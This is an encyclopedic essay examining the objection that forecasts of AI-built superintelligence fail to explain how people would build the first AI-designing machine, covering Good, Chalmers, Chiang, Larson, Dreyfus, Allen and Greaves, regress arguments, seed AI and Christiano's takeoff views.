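# The bootstrapping objection to superintelligence: who builds the AI that builds it?

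## The argument that AI will build superintelligence

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than the most capable humans in nearly all intellectual work. Many people who forecast it expect human engineers to build an AI that is better than people at designing AI, and expect that AI and its successors to design superintelligence. The bootstrapping objection is that this only moves the problem back a step, because someone must still explain how people build the first of these AIs. The name comes from the old joke about lifting oneself off the ground by one's own bootstraps.

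The philosopher David Thorstad, who criticizes the forecast, lists among its defenders the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Stuart Russell. Companies now act on a version of it, and *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found that researchers remain divided over whether such a process can lead to runaway improvement.

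### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Most versions of the argument go back to one paragraph by the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

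Good's definition opens with "Let", as a geometry proof might open with "Let ABC be a triangle". He assumes that the machine exists and works out what would follow. He therefore concludes only that if people ever have an ultraintelligent machine, they will soon have much better ones. His paragraph gives no reason to think they will ever have the first one. Because he defines the machine as better than everyone at every intellectual activity, it is automatically better than everyone at designing machines. But a machine that meets such a demanding definition is also harder to build, and Good takes for granted that it has been built.

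Good stated the conditional even more plainly in an earlier version, an IBM lecture published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He began with "Once a machine is designed that is good enough", suggested a price of $100 million, and said the machine could then be put to work designing a better one. He also guessed that no mechanical brain would be much use until it came near a critical size. If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones.

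Good's 1965 paper offers no blueprint for an ultraintelligent machine, and he expected a good deal of big talk and small-scale building before anyone could draw one up. He thought the first such machine would probably use a very large artificial neural network, do a vast number of operations in parallel, handle ordinary language well, and learn from reward and punishment much as a child does. He put the chance of its arriving within the twentieth century at better than even. He was wrong about the date, but his description matches what AI companies build now reasonably well.

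Good also ran into a small bootstrapping problem over money. At ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He proposed a gradual solution, in which people and computers working closely together would, by about 1980, achieve results impressive enough to attract large grants.

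### Chalmers's three premises

Good's paragraph is so compressed that it is hard to see where one might disagree with it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took it apart into premises so that an opponent would have to say which one fails. He used three labels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. Others call this human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI).
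- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++ is superintelligence, which Chalmers pictured as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

In its shortest form the argument runs: there will be AI+; if there is AI+, there will be AI++; so there will be AI++. Good's reasoning supports the second step. Of the first, Chalmers wrote that it "needs independent support", and to show where the support might come from he split it in two. That gives three premises:

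1. The equivalence premise holds that there will be human-level AI before long. It brings machines up to the level of an ordinary person.
2. The extension premise holds that if there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after. It takes machines from the ordinary person past the best one.
3. The amplification premise holds that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. It covers the remaining distance to superintelligence, and it is where Good's machines that design machines come in.

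Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he considered both cautious. Each premise also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers deliberately kept the term narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if a defeater could be anything that might prevent superintelligence. Not knowing how to build human-level AI is therefore not a defeater. If people never gain that ability, the equivalence premise is false.

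In Chalmers's argument, people build the human-level AI. When he defends the extension premise, he again has people in mind, improving the method that gave them human-level AI. Only the amplification premise requires an AI to design a better AI. The bootstrapping objection therefore bears on the first two premises, where no superhuman designer is yet available. Chalmers allows that a system well below human level overall might be able to improve itself, and the chain could then start with that system. He does not find it obvious, though, that such systems are possible.

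His main evidence for the equivalence premise was that brains are machines that people might copy and that evolution has already produced human intelligence once. He considered software the biggest bottleneck and acknowledged that, in 2010, no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

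### Three questions that debates run together

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement adds to the ability to make the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits him with distinguishing a system that gets better at its tasks from one that gets better at improving. The word "self" is used loosely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the phrase both to an AI that edits its own files and to an AI that builds an entirely new system, and in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) the process can also include human researchers and automated tests. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to superintelligence driven by recursive self-improvement. The first machine is the first AI that can design a better AI than its makers could.

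The forecast raises three questions. How do people make the first machine? Can that machine make something better than itself? How far does the process then go?

Chalmers filled in a step that Good had left implicit, which shows that the machine can design a machine better than itself. Suppose people designed the machine, and suppose it designs machines better than people can. Then it can design something better than the best machine people could design. Since people designed it, it can design something better than itself. This argument is sound as long as "people" means the same thing throughout. Good's definition compares the machine with any one man, however clever, but a modern AI company has a large staff, many computers and years of accumulated know-how. A machine that beat the best single engineer might still fall short of the company that made it. Requiring the first machine to beat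 all its makers together solves this problem, but makes that machine harder to build.

Even if each machine can build a better one, the total improvement may be limited. Chalmers considered a case in which a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The machines keep improving for ever, but their intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. In its models, Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, because it may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

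None of this explains how people would make the first machine. Even proof that returns to AI research never diminish would not help an engineer who did not know how to build an AI researcher. Nor would a complete design for the first machine show whether its descendants would stop improving after two generations. People confuse these questions because "AI will improve itself" sounds like an answer to all three. Current figures can cause the same confusion. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) sets this claim beside Good's paragraph. The figure may be some evidence of how close the first machine is, but it does not by itself show that each improvement makes the next one easier.

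### Who builds the first machine?

The bootstrapping objection is about how people make the first machine, so it matters how they make AI now. Developers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training method, and training then sets the model's internal numbers, called weights. The usual architecture is the transformer, a neural network with many layers of simple connected units, in which the weights fix how strongly one unit affects another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the work into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples. A language model typically has to predict the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training,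 developers refine the model with more carefully chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. Engineers don't pick the individual weights, and they don't have to know in advance what internal mechanism the training will find. Designing a better AI today therefore mostly means finding a better architecture, better data or a better way to train, and the first machine would have to do this better than its makers.

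In the simplest version of the objection, Ana predicts superintelligence within twenty years, and Ben asks who will build it, given that nobody knows how. Ana answers that an AI better than people at designing AI will build it. Ben asks who will build that AI. If Ana says an earlier AI will, Ben can repeat the question for as long as she gives the same kind of answer. Philosophers call this a regress, a chain of explanations in which each answer raises the same question again. If Ana instead says people will build it, Ben can ask how, which is the kind of question she was trying to avoid by appealing to AI.

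Ben has not called superintelligence impossible, and he may well agree that the first machine would go on to build better ones. The neuroscientist Christof Koch took a similar position in "Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?", his 2015 Scientific American review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Koch pointed out that Bostrom does not explain how anyone would program an AI with the general abilities of a person. Yet Koch saw no principle that would rule out a machine more intelligent than anyone alive, and he wanted readers to take Bostrom's basic theory seriously.

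Ana can reply that moving a problem back a step is progress if the earlier step is smaller, and she may think that an AI that is good at designing AI is far easier to build than a superintelligence. Ben will answer that a machine able to do better research than an entire AI company already has most of the abilities he wanted explained.

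## The objection and its main versions

The bootstrapping objection has at least four versions. Ted Chiang objects that Good defined his ultraintelligent machine without showing that anyone could build it. Erik Larson argues that nobody knows how to get from specialised systems to general intelligence. Hubert Dreyfus warned that early success does not show that researchers are on the way there. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves held that people must understand the mind before they can build one. Critics often raise these objections together, but they rest on different premises, so a new AI system can be evidence against one without weakening the others.

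### Defining a machine does not show that it can be built

In the New Yorker essay *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2021) compared Good's paragraph with Anselm of Canterbury's eleventh-century proof of God's existence. Anselm defined God as the greatest being anyone can imagine. He reasoned that a God who did not exist would be less great than one who did, so God must exist. Critics have long objected that defining something cannot make it exist.

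Chiang thinks Good does something similar. A reader who accepts Good's definition as harmless soon finds that he has agreed to an intelligence explosion. But a definition, Chiang writes, is "not sufficient reason to think that we can construct such a device". His objection has two premises:

1. Good's paragraph offers nothing in support of the first machine except a definition of it.
2. A definition is no evidence that anything fits it.

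Both premises are true, so the paragraph alone is no reason to expect the first machine.

The comparison with Anselm is still a little unfair to Good. Anselm argued that God exists by treating existence as part of greatness. A parallel argument from Good would be that a machine that does not exist cannot outthink anybody, so the cleverest machine must exist. But Good's conclusion was only a conditional. Similarly, if a "master workshop" is defined as one that can build a better workshop than itself, anyone who owned one could soon own a better one, but that is no reason to expect one to open next year. Good's conditional becomes a problem only when someone uses it as a forecast.

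Chiang names three later books that describe recursive self-improvement: Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*. Bostrom spends a chapter on possible ways to reach superintelligence, including copying a human brain in software, before he asks how fast it might improve, so he doesn't rely on a definition. Russell lists breakthroughs he thought AI researchers still had to make, including a real command of language and the ability to build up new concepts over time. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vinge expected writing the software to be "a tricky process, involving lots of false starts". Chalmers, as the previous section explained, defended the equivalence premise separately. Their arguments may be bad, but Chiang needs more than the Anselm comparison to answer them.

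He also argues that if intelligence could raise intelligence, there should be signs of it among people. Yet nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has found a way to take another person from 70 to 100, which ought to be easier than creating a mind beyond any human one. This is weak evidence about AI, because an engineer can rewrite a program, run it for a week and restore the old version if the change was a mistake, which a surgeon can't do with a brain.

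Chiang's other thought experiment is more damaging to Ana. He imagines an AI that equals an average programmer, runs a hundred times faster than a person and works alone for a year. It would do a hundred years of work, which at a thousand lines of code a day is almost enough to write Windows XP, supposedly 45 million lines long. Chiang doubts that it would produce a smarter AI, because that would take a research breakthrough that an average programmer might never make. If he is right, human-level AI is not automatically the first machine, and Chalmers's extension premise needs a separate argument.

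Chiang then suggests that engineers might have to create many human-level AIs to get a brilliant one. Only one person in several thousand earns a doctorate in physics, so getting a single AI physicist might take several thousand AIs. But a company that had one good AI physicist could copy it and run as many as its computers allowed. Chiang's stronger point is that discoveries come from many people building on each other's work, and a company would have to reproduce that process too.

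### No known route from narrow systems to general intelligence

The computer scientist Erik Larson made the best-known recent case that the route to human-level AI is missing. The myth in the title of his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is that such AI is only a matter of time because people have already started down the path to it. Larson wrote that this path "exists only in our imaginations". A narrow system does one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising faces, while a general one handles whatever tasks come up. Larson thought that success with narrow systems brought nobody closer to a general one.

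Larson's argument distinguishes three kinds of inference. Deduction derives conclusions from known rules. Induction finds a pattern in many examples. Abduction, a term from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, is guessing the explanation for an observation. For example, a woman who finds her street wet on a cloudless morning may guess that a water main has burst. She has no rule from which to deduce this, and she may never have seen a burst main. Larson argued that early AI programs relied on deduction and that machine learning relies on induction, but that general intelligence needs abduction. He concluded that better induction would not help, because nobody has a theory of how to give a machine abduction.

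In a chapter called "The Superintelligence Error", Larson used this against Good. He complained that Good treated intelligence as a single quantity that a machine could apply to itself to get more of it, and never explained how. No intelligent creature we know of, including humans, has designed a more intelligent version of itself. In Larson's view, anyone who appeals to a self-improving machine is assuming that the machine contains the missing theory of how to do this.

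Later systems have passed several of the limits Larson described. He thought nobody, with the knowledge of the time, could make a machine that read a newspaper or held a basic conversation. Chatbots now do both. He also emphasized Winograd schemas, short puzzles about pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small" it means the suitcase. Seeing why requires some knowledge of trophies and suitcases. Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues reported in 2019, two years before Larson's book appeared, that a language model had solved about nine in ten of the original puzzles. They suspected that clues in the wording had helped it and wrote a harder set, on which models at first did worse. Newer models have closed most of that gap.

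Abduction is harder to settle, because Larson never gave a test for it that everyone would accept. AI systems now suggest why a program crashed and then check the suggestion, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. This could be described as abduction, or as induction from enough text to get the same results. Either description weakens Larson's argument, because these systems grew out of the deep learning that he said was leading nowhere in particular.

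Larson's point about the route has held up better. Nobody has written down a list of steps and shown that they lead to the first machine. Experts also don't agree that current systems are already such machines. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, a loose term for the point at which machines surpass human abilities and the future becomes very hard to predict. It answered that AI cannot yet learn as it goes along or make itself smarter.

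Larson has kept to his view. Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen* (2024) describes an interview in which he said forecasters wrongly assume the brain is like a machine. He may be right that the assumption is wrong, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. A calculator does long division without working like a child's brain, and a machine might design AI without working like an engineer's brain.

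An old, general reply to Larson is that not knowing a route doesn't mean there isn't one. The mathematician and AI pioneer Papert (1968) made this point against an earlier critic in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, arguing that Dreyfus's failure to imagine an algorithm for some human ability did not show that none existed. Larson could accept this and still ask why anyone should be confident that a route will be found.

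### Early success does not show that one is on the way

Ana can answer that AI keeps getting better, so researchers must be taking the right approach, even if they can't yet see how it will succeed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who began criticising AI in 1965, spent much of his career attacking this argument. As *Dreyfus on the "Fringe"* recounts, he told researchers at the outset that they could do nothing "directly" to produce human-like intelligence. He thought they should aim for a partnership in which people and computers each did what they did best.

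In 2012 Dreyfus looked back over half a century of what he called first-step fallacies, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to assume that a first success lies on a continuous path to human-level AI, so that any improvement, however small, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, joked that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon. Dreyfus argued that early success gives no assurance that continuing in the same way will reach the goal.

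The joke illustrates that a record of improvement on some measure doesn't show whether the method has a ceiling. A monkey at the top of a tree is a few metres nearer the moon, and it can get nearer still by finding taller trees. A chart of its best heights would show steady improvement. But it will never reach the moon, because that takes a rocket, and climbing trees doesn't teach anyone how to build one.

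Dreyfus pointed to several projects that did well at first and then, he held, met obstacles their builders had not foreseen. In the 1960s researchers wrote programs that solved puzzles and followed orders in tiny artificial worlds, where the programmers had written down every relevant object and rule. They expected to extend these programs to the real world. But a program in the real world faces an enormous number of facts, only a few of which matter at any moment, and the rules for deciding which ones matter need further rules. Later Douglas Lenat tried to give a computer common sense by having people type in facts for years. The roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like robots and hoped to progress from them to a humanoid.

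Dreyfus was right that early success is compatible with a later obstacle, and that past researchers were often too sure of themselves. But it doesn't follow, as he concluded, that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI at all. Early success can be evidence of progress without guaranteeing it.

A made-up calculation shows the difference. Suppose a new method has a 10 per cent chance of leading to the first machine, and that every method that will get there passes some early test, as do half of the dead ends. Out of a hundred such methods, the ten that would succeed and 45 of the ninety dead ends would pass, so a method that passes has a 10 in 55 chance of success, or about 18 per cent. If 95 per cent of the dead ends pass, the chance is only about 10.5 per cent, barely above the original 10. Dreyfus's history is best read as a case for the second assumption,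 since dead ends in AI have nearly always looked good at the start.

A success therefore counts for more the harder it would be for a dead-end approach to achieve. An obstacle that a sceptic named in advance is a better test than one that an enthusiast picked afterwards, and Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus credited with naming the fallacy, supplied one. In 1960 he argued that no program he could imagine would correctly translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. The translator has to realise that the pen is an enclosure for children, since a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen, and Bar-Hillel thought a machine would need a whole encyclopedia to know that. Current language models have no trouble translating the sentence.

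In a joint essay, Dreyfus and Dreyfus described two rival schools of AI. One used logic and saw both minds and computers as systems that manipulate symbols, while the other used statistics and saw itself as an idealised science of the brain. Most of the failures in Dreyfus's history belong to the first school, and today's systems descend from the second. The brothers thought neural networks had a very long way to go too. Still, the failure of hand-written rules is poor evidence about systthat nobody writes by hand. Anyone who uses Dreyfus to argue against language models has to identify an obstacle ahead of them, or at least explain why one is likely.

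### Whether people must understand the mind first

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in about 2045. They accepted that computers would keep getting faster but denied that speed was enough. Somebody also had to write the software, and they held that nobody could do so without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition".

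Allen and Greaves expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Discoveries also come irregularly, and occasionally one forces researchers to rethink what they thought was settled. Kurzweil's smooth curves might describe progress in computer chips, but Allen and Greaves saw no sign that brain science was progressing that way.

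The research group AI Impacts laid out the argument step by step in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Each of these is unlikely by 2045, so human-level AI is unlikely by then. The argument is valid, but whether it succeeds depends on its claims about speed, and AI Impacts found too little support for those. Allen and Greaves described progress as slow and the remaining distance as great, but one can't work out an arrival date without comparable measures of both.

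Fookeer's *Is the Singularity Problem Just Fiction?* retells an analogy about duplicating a brain. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how the parts work together. Chiang's essay illustrates the same difficulty with the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have mapped every connection among its 302 neurons, but they still don't completely understand the worm's behavior.

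Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), which began by saying that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil's main argument was about how complicated a brain's design can be. Allen and Greaves had described the brain as a mass of structures that evolution had shaped one by one. Kurzweil pointed out that the plan for building a brain has to fit into the human genome. By his estimate, the genome holds about 50 million bytes once the repetition is removed, and about half of that concerns the brain. Twenty-five million bytes is a lot, but plenty of commercial software is longer. He accepted that learning adds a great deal more, but AI systems can learn too. The brain gets its trillions of connections from so short a plan by repeating the same patterns of neurons.

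This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the brain's design is endlessly complicated, but it does not show that people will find the design soon. Twenty-five million bytes is 200 million binary digits, which can be arranged in 2 to the power of 200 million ways, and nearly all of those arrangements are useless. A short design can still be hard to find, just as a six-digit safe combination is short but hard to guess. Kurzweil also needed a claim about the pace of research. He compared technological progress to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable although the path of each molecule is not, and thought that single research projects might stall while the field as a whole advanced on schedule. The comparison would be convincing if the field consisted of a vast number of small, independent projects, but averaging won't make progress predictable if everything depends on two or three big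 ideas.

In an earlier talk for Edge, *The Singularity*, Kurzweil had called software the controversial part of his forecast and answered that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially. So, like Allen and Greaves, he expected the software to come largely from brain science, and he disagreed with them mostly about how long that would take.

In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the blogger Cannon (2011) attacked the premise they shared. He argued that people can scan and simulate things they don't understand, so a sufficiently detailed copy of a brain might think even if nobody knew how. Allen and Greaves had already argued that a scan must capture how the brain's parts behave as well as where they are. Cannon agreed, but answered that scanners might come to capture behavior too. He made a useful distinction, since copying a brain requires knowing what each kind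 of neuron does when it receives a signal, but not how billions of neurons together produce a thought. But in 2011 nobody knew what each kind of neuron does either, and Cannon's confidence came from extending a trend in scanner resolution.

Later developments didn't fit either side's argument very well. The most capable AI systems were created from scratch, the option Allen and Greaves had discussed most briefly. Training a model requires neither a theory of cognition nor a brain scan. To show the weakness of AI, Allen and Greaves had cited medical programs that contained immense detail about the body but still "can't deduce that a tightrope walker would have a great sense of balance". An ordinary chatbot now makes that deduction immediately, and its developers can't fully explain how.

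The general claim that people can't create such abilities without first understanding them is therefore false. Evolution was already evidence against it, since it produced these abilities without understanding anything. Allen and Greaves could make the narrower claim that people will need a science of the mind to get from present systems to the first machine. That may be true, but they would have to explain why training, which has produced conversation and working code without such a science, will fail at research in particular.

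### What each version would prove

None of these critics shows that the first machine is impossible, and most of them don't try to. Chiang says that his essay doesn't prove this and doubts that anyone could. He compares himself to people who reject Anselm's argument without claiming that there is no God. If his objection is sound, it removes one reason for expecting the first machine but doesn't affect any others. Dreyfus's objection would likewise show that a run of successes can't by itself justify confidence, but the next success could still produce the machine.

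Larson is harder to place because he makes two claims of different strength. The first, that nobody knows a route to general intelligence, would mean only that the case for the first machine is incomplete. The second, that induction can never amount to general intelligence, would mean that machine learning as he understood it will not produce the first machine, however much data and computing power it has, though people could still find another method. Later systems have weakened this second claim more than any other part of his case.

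Allen and Greaves argue that a singularity is far off, though they accept that it might happen one day. They expected people at the end of the century to still be wondering whether it was near. Theirs is the only one of the four arguments that implies even a rough date, which makes it the easiest to test.

Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Smith, a philosopher, argue that systems more powerful than humans are impossible because the brain is too complex for any mathematical model that a computer could run. Even if that were true, they would still need to show that nothing simpler than a brain could do the work of an AI researcher.

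The force of Ben's objection depends on how confident Ana is. If she is 95 per cent sure of superintelligence within twenty years, a gap in her case is a serious problem, and the arguments of Chiang, Larson or Dreyfus may be enough to make her lower that figure. If she gives it a 10 per cent chance, she has already allowed for much uncertainty about how it would be built. To lower her estimate much further, Ben would need an argument that the first machine is far away or that nobody can build it.

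## Whether the chain of builders has a beginning

When Ben asks who builds the AI that builds the next AI, he implies that the process Ana forecasts could never start. He is objecting to the structure of her argument, so one can test his objection without knowing anything about computers. Philosophers have argued about regresses since antiquity, and they distinguish those that make an explanation fail from harmless ones.

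### Borrowed sugar and the first hammer

A regress is vicious if each explanation works only if the next one does, and there is always a next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* illustrates this with a bag of sugar that Anne borrowed from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If Devi didn't borrow the sugar, it came from her, however many people borrowed it in between. But if the line of borrowers never ends, Anne has gained a bag of sugar without anyone else losing one, and nothing explains where it came from.

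Some endless chains are harmless. Every whole number has a successor, but this causes no problem for arithmetic because zero does not depend on one. In Good's intelligence explosion, each machine likewise builds a better one, perhaps forever, but the first machine doesn't depend on the later ones. Ben is asking about the chain in the other direction, from a superintelligence to its builder and then to the builder's builder.

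A few philosophers defend endless chains even in that direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ricki Bliss's view that the next member of such a chain is a perfectly good explanation of the one before, although nothing explains why the chain has any members at all. Whether that is enough depends on what one wanted to know. Ben wants to know how there could be any AIs that design AIs, so Bliss's view doesn't help Ana, and her chain has to stop somewhere.

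Spinoza's seventeenth-century philosophical work *On the Improvement of the Understanding* (also translated as *Treatise on the Emendation of the Intellect*) explains how such a chain can stop. Spinoza wanted a method of finding truth that didn't require a second method to find it, and a third to find the second. He compared this regress to an argument that nobody can ever have worked iron, because working iron requires a hammer, making that hammer requires another hammer, and so on without end.

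Spinoza answered that people began with "instruments supplied by nature". They used these to make very simple things, slowly and badly. With those they made harder things with less effort, and eventually complicated machinery. The argument about iron assumes that only a hammer can make a hammer, but people could have made the first one with a stone. That hammer didn't have to be good, as long as it helped someone make the next.

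Tools can help improve tools of the same kind. In the 2008 post that opens his published debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson says that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second, and he notes that these relations can form loops. For example, a smith can use a bad hammer to make a better hammer. This sounds circular only if both are called "the hammer", because they are different objects and the bad one came first. "AI builds AI" sounds circular for the same reason.

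Ben's regress therefore needs the premise that only an AI can make an AI that designs AI. Nobody believes this, and Ana can say that people make the first one. But Spinoza's readers owned hammers, so they knew the argument about iron was wrong before he told them why, whereas Ana has no first machine to show anybody. A contemporary of Spinoza's could have told the same story about a perpetual motion machine, starting with crude wheels and using them to make better ones, and the machine would still have been impossible to build.

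### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers numbered the builders when he defended his amplification premise, the step from AI above human level to superintelligence. He called the first AI more intelligent than any human AI₁, and its creator AI₀, whether that creator is human or artificial. The difference in intelligence between them is δ (delta), and one system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. AI₂ is a system that AI₁ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AI₁. In general, each AIₙ creates AIₙ₊₁. The argument has three premises:

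1. If there is an AI more intelligent than any human, there is an AI₁.
2. For every n above 0, if AIₙ exists, then AIₙ₊₁ will exist, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.

The first premise is true by definition, because if there are any such AIs, one of them came first. The third is that enough steps add up to a large increase in intelligence. The argument depends mostly on the second, which Chalmers supports with his proportionality thesis. Roughly, this thesis is that a significantly more intelligent designer can create something significantly more intelligent than anything the lesser designer can create.

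For n = 1, this is the argument that Good's machine can design something better than itself. AI₁ can create a system at least δ better than anything AI₀ can create. Since AI₀ can create AI₁, AI₁ can create a system at least δ better than itself, which is AI₂. By the same reasoning, since AI₁ can create AI₂, AI₂ can create AI₃.

Chalmers allows δ to be a ratio, which makes it easy to count the steps. Suppose AI₁ is 10 per cent more intelligent than the most intelligent person, each later AI improves on its maker by the same ratio, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence. Since 1.1⁴⁹ is a little over 100, AI₄₉ would be superintelligent. If the ratio is only 1 per cent, it takes 463 steps. With a smaller δ, AI₁ is easier to build, but the second premise has to hold many more times.

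The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that the gains might shrink at each step and approach a limit. In his reply to critics, Chalmers pointed out that the definition of the series rules this out, because each AI must be more intelligent than its maker by at least δ. McDermott could still deny that the next AI in the series will exist, but that would mean rejecting the second premise, for which he would need a reason.

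This form of argument is called mathematical induction. It needs a first case and a rule that leads from each case to the next. The second premise provides only the rule, which starts at n = 1 and so doesn't cover the step from AI₀ to AI₁. That is why Chalmers also needed the equivalence and extension premises.

AI₁ is the first AI more intelligent than any human, so AI₀ must be either a human or an AI no more intelligent than the cleverest person. If AI₀ is human, the chain of builders starts there. If it is an AI, something made it, and Ben can ask what made its maker. But he can't go on asking for ever, because every builder existed before the thing it built, and electronic computers have existed for only about eighty years. Even if each AI took just a day to make the next, Ben would reach a human after at most about thirty thousand questions.

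The chain has a beginning, so the charge of infinite regress fails. Ben can still question one link, which is whether people can make AI₁ or something that will lead to it. He has lost less than it might seem, because Chiang and Larson were objecting to that link and neither thought the chain was literally endless.

Chalmers mentions two ways people might be able to make human-level AI but not AI₁. Humans might already be about as intelligent as anything can be, or their ability to create intelligence might run out at exactly their own level. He finds neither very plausible, and the second would be quite a coincidence. So most of the difficulty probably lies in reaching human level at all.

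Chalmers also showed how to make the link smaller by leaving out general intelligence. His argument works for any ability if having more of it brings at least a proportionate increase in the power to create systems that have it. He suggests programming, in which case people would need to make a system that programs better than they do, even if it was bad at cooking or diplomacy. Ben can reply that finding a better way to train an AI takes more than programming. Chiang meant to illustrate this with his example of an average programmer who works for a hundred years without a breakthrough.

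### Starting from a seed

Another way to shrink the link is to start with a less capable AI. A seed AI is below human level overall but can improve itself up to and past that level. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have invented the term and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Another subscriber asked how he would make a program "understand" anything. In reply, Yudkowsky referred him to a section of his web page on AI design called "Representing, Noticing, Understanding, and Inventing".

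Yudkowsky returned to the idea of a seed AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a paper on how to design a benevolent AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum that grew up around his writing, says that such a program would probably start with minimal intelligence and reach human level over many rounds of rewriting. It says the hard part would be creating "adequate starting conditions". The entry also calls a seed AI an artificial general intelligence, which in the usual sense would put it at human level from the start. If it must start at that level, it doesn't reduce what humans have to build first.

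Chalmers allowed that the chain could start with a system below human level but doubted that any such system exists, because the clearest example of something that can amplify intelligence is a human being. In a footnote he offered two candidates. One was Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was worthwhile, but in 2010 nobody had built one and the practical obstacles were large. The other was evolution, in which less intelligent creatures give rise to more intelligent ones. Chalmers set it aside because he meant a more direct kind of creation.

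His doubt is stronger than this brief remark suggests, because his own argument for the second premise doesn't apply to a seed AI. AI₁ can improve on itself because it is a better designer than whoever made it. But a seed AI is a worse designer than its makers, so we can't infer what it can build from the fact that they built it.

A seed AI can be useful even if it is a worse designer than its makers. A mediocre proofreader will find mistakes in a good writer's manuscript, because the writer didn't have time to look for all of them. A seed AI could similarly try thousands of small changes that its makers didn't have time to try. But the proofreader soon runs out of mistakes she can notice, and correcting the manuscript doesn't make her better at proofreading. To keep improving, the seed AI would have to make corrections that also make it better at finding further corrections, and by enough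 that it doesn't run out.

Yudkowsky knew that the early stages might be slow. In a message about milestones for seed AI, he distinguished "weakly" self-improving processes, such as ordinary learning, from "strongly" self-improving ones, in which a system deliberately changes its own contents or code. In his two examples of the weak kind, the improvement came from a powerful outside process that didn't itself become more powerful. He concluded that one can't safely assume even exponential growth when a system first starts to improve itself. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, wrote that attempts to build a self-improving system had failed consistently for half a century.

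### Mediocre before great

The AI researcher Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) gave Ana a better way to divide the link, although its subject was how sudden the changes that powerful AI brings to the world would be. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Some people thought self-improvement would make the change more sudden. Christiano replied that before any AI is great at improving itself, there will be one that is "mediocre at self-improvement". A worse version of something is usually easier to make, and if it is nearly as useful, somebody will probably make it first.

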